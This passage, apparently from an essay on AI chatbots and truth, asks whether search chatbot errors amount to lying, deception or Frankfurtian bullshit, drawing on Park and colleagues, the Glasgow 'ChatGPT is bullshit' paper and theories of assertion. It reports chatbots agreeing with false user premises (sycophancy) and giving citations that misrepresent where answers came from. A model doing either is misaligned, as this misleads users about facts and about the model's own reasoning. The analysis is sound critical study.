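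One way to apply the functional view is to check whether the errors favour what the user wants or already believes. Errors that result from a reward for pleasing people should do so, while accidental errors should show no such tendency. Some errors of search chatbots do fit this pattern. Mistral's Le Chat repeated far more false claims when NewsGuard's questions assumed they were true, and GPT-5 did not challenge most false premises. Park and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of deception, so agreement with a false premise is a better candidate for functional deception than most search chatbot errors. However, a false premise can also misdirect the search, which would be an innocent explanation for the pattern.

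### Whether chatbots are indifferent to truth

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense because ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. If it has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce humanlike text, and accuracy is at most a side effect. They call speech produced with this indifference *soft* bullshit, and reserve *hard* bullshit for cases in which the speaker also tries to mislead people about what it is doing. They think ChatGPT may also produce hard bullshit, because its designers made it seem like a speaker with beliefs.

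They expect that connecting a model to a search engine or database would change little, because they think the model uses retrieved text to make its reply more convincing, not to pass on the information.

The paper drew several replies. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, whose author also published a response to the paper, argues that the paper misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose concern was moral. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. Soft bullshit is meant to survive this objection because it requires no intention. But a rock has no concern for truth either, as the Glasgow philosophers acknowledge, and a rock does not bullshit. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like statements.

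That answer is still too broad. A program that turns thermometer readings into sentences has no concern for truth, yet its sentences are accurate because they depend on the temperature. A machine should be judged by whether its statements depend on the evidence, and search chatbots do better on this test than the Glasgow argument predicts. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, chatbots answered far more news questions correctly with search than without it, so their answers depended on the retrieved text.

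The charge is stronger if it concerns the quality of the evidence. In the test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, models hardly favoured true figures or reliable sites. Such a model responds to what pages contain but much less to whether they are right, and "indifferent to truth" describes that weak response to accuracy fairly well. The label also applies less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest. Chatbots often apologise when a user corrects them, and *Chatbot apologies* points out that nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion does. Calling an empty apology bullshit would require broadening Frankfurt's concept beyond assertions.

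### A repeated falsehood, a conflation and an unfaithful citation

Six chatbots repeated the false claim that Zelensky had banned Truth Social. If whoever invented the story knew it was false and wanted people to believe it, that person lied, even though chatbots passed the claim on. A person can lie to other people through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. A propagandist who publishes for chatbots to reach their users does the same, and deceives every user who believes the claim.

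Google's summary about eating rocks also repeated a falsehood, but The Onion did not expect anyone to believe the story. If deception requires intent, the two errors therefore get different verdicts, although both systems restated a false page. Under the functional view, they get the same verdict. Park and colleagues classify a model's repetition of common misconceptions from its training text as deception, on the grounds that training aimed at imitating text and not at truth. That reasoning extends only weakly to retrieved pages, because developers make models follow those pages to make answers more accurate. Following a false page is therefore a failed attempt at truth.

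No one lies when a chatbot conflates information. SeeKeR named Terry Teachout as the author of *The New Jim Crow*, which no page had claimed. Nothing suggests that the wrong name would please a user more than the right one, so the error serves no outcome that training might have rewarded. Park and colleagues explicitly exclude such inventions because they do not involve an AI system systematically manipulating anyone. The answer misleads anyone who believes it. It is soft bullshit to the extent that nothing in SeeKeR checked whether Teachout wrote the book, and BlenderBot 3 had no such check either.

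An unfaithful citation can cause two false beliefs. For example, the AI summary that described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon could mislead a reader about both the mission and what the cited page says. The link could also mislead the reader about the chatbot, because it suggests that the system based its statement on that page. Citations can therefore encourage the same kind of mistake that ELIZA did, in which people credit a program with work it hasn't done.

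Even a correct answer with a supporting link can have this effect. If the link is post-rationalised, as in the Berlin example, the reader learns the right capital but gets a wrong impression of where the answer came from. This is closer than the other cases to what Frankfurt described, because the facts are right and only the way the answer was produced is misrepresented. Someone can be responsible for this even if the model intends nothing. A company that designs a system to write first and find links afterwards knows the order of the steps. If it presents those links as the sources of the answer, it misleads users about its product, which it could avoid by labelling them "related pages".

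### Who is making the statement

The page's author, the company and the chatbot could each be responsible for a false answer. The author asserted only what is on the page, so the author is responsible for a falsehood the chatbot repeats from it, but not for a conflation, a misreading or a summary that omits the word "satire".

On one account of deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a deceiver has to produce the misleading evidence. If Andrew convinces Ben that there are vampires in England by getting him to read a book that argues for them, Andrew deceives Ben only if he wrote the book. An ordinary search engine that lists a false page is like someone who hands over another person's book. A chatbot that restates the claim in its own sentence, without attributing it to the page, is closer to someone who wrote the book. Replacing lists of links with written answers therefore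 moves part of the responsibility from the page's author to whoever supplies the answer.

The company chose to supply the chatbot, but usually nobody there has read a reply when it appears. Nobody at the company therefore believes the statement to be false, so it can't be a lie by the company. The position is different once someone reports an error. James Keene alleges that Google's summaries continued to contain false claims about him after he had reported them. A company in that situation would know of the falsehood, and if it did nothing, it would be showing indifference rather than an intention to deceive. Frankfurt's concept fits a company better than a model here, because the people who run a company can care whether its product's statements are true. Companies also make their own claims, such as Meta's advertised reduction in BlenderBot's factual errors, and the ordinary standards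 for human statements apply to these.

The case for treating the chatbot itself as the speaker depends on what an assertion is. The philosopher Andreas Stokke defines asserting something as saying it and thereby proposing that everyone in the conversation take it for granted. Chatbots' replies can function this way. Tests by Pagadala and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer left in a conversation can lead a model to repeat the mistake. But Stokke's definition requires a proposal, and whether a model can propose anything is part of the same dispute over whether it has intentions.

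Jennifer Saul, another philosopher, holds that people lie only if they believe they are in a setting where speakers vouch for what they say. It is unclear whether a chatbot's reply is given in such a setting. A notice that the system can make mistakes suggests that nobody is vouching for the answer, while links and a confident tone suggest that somebody is. The company controls both signals and can reconcile them by hedging sentences it cannot support or by checking them before showing the answer.
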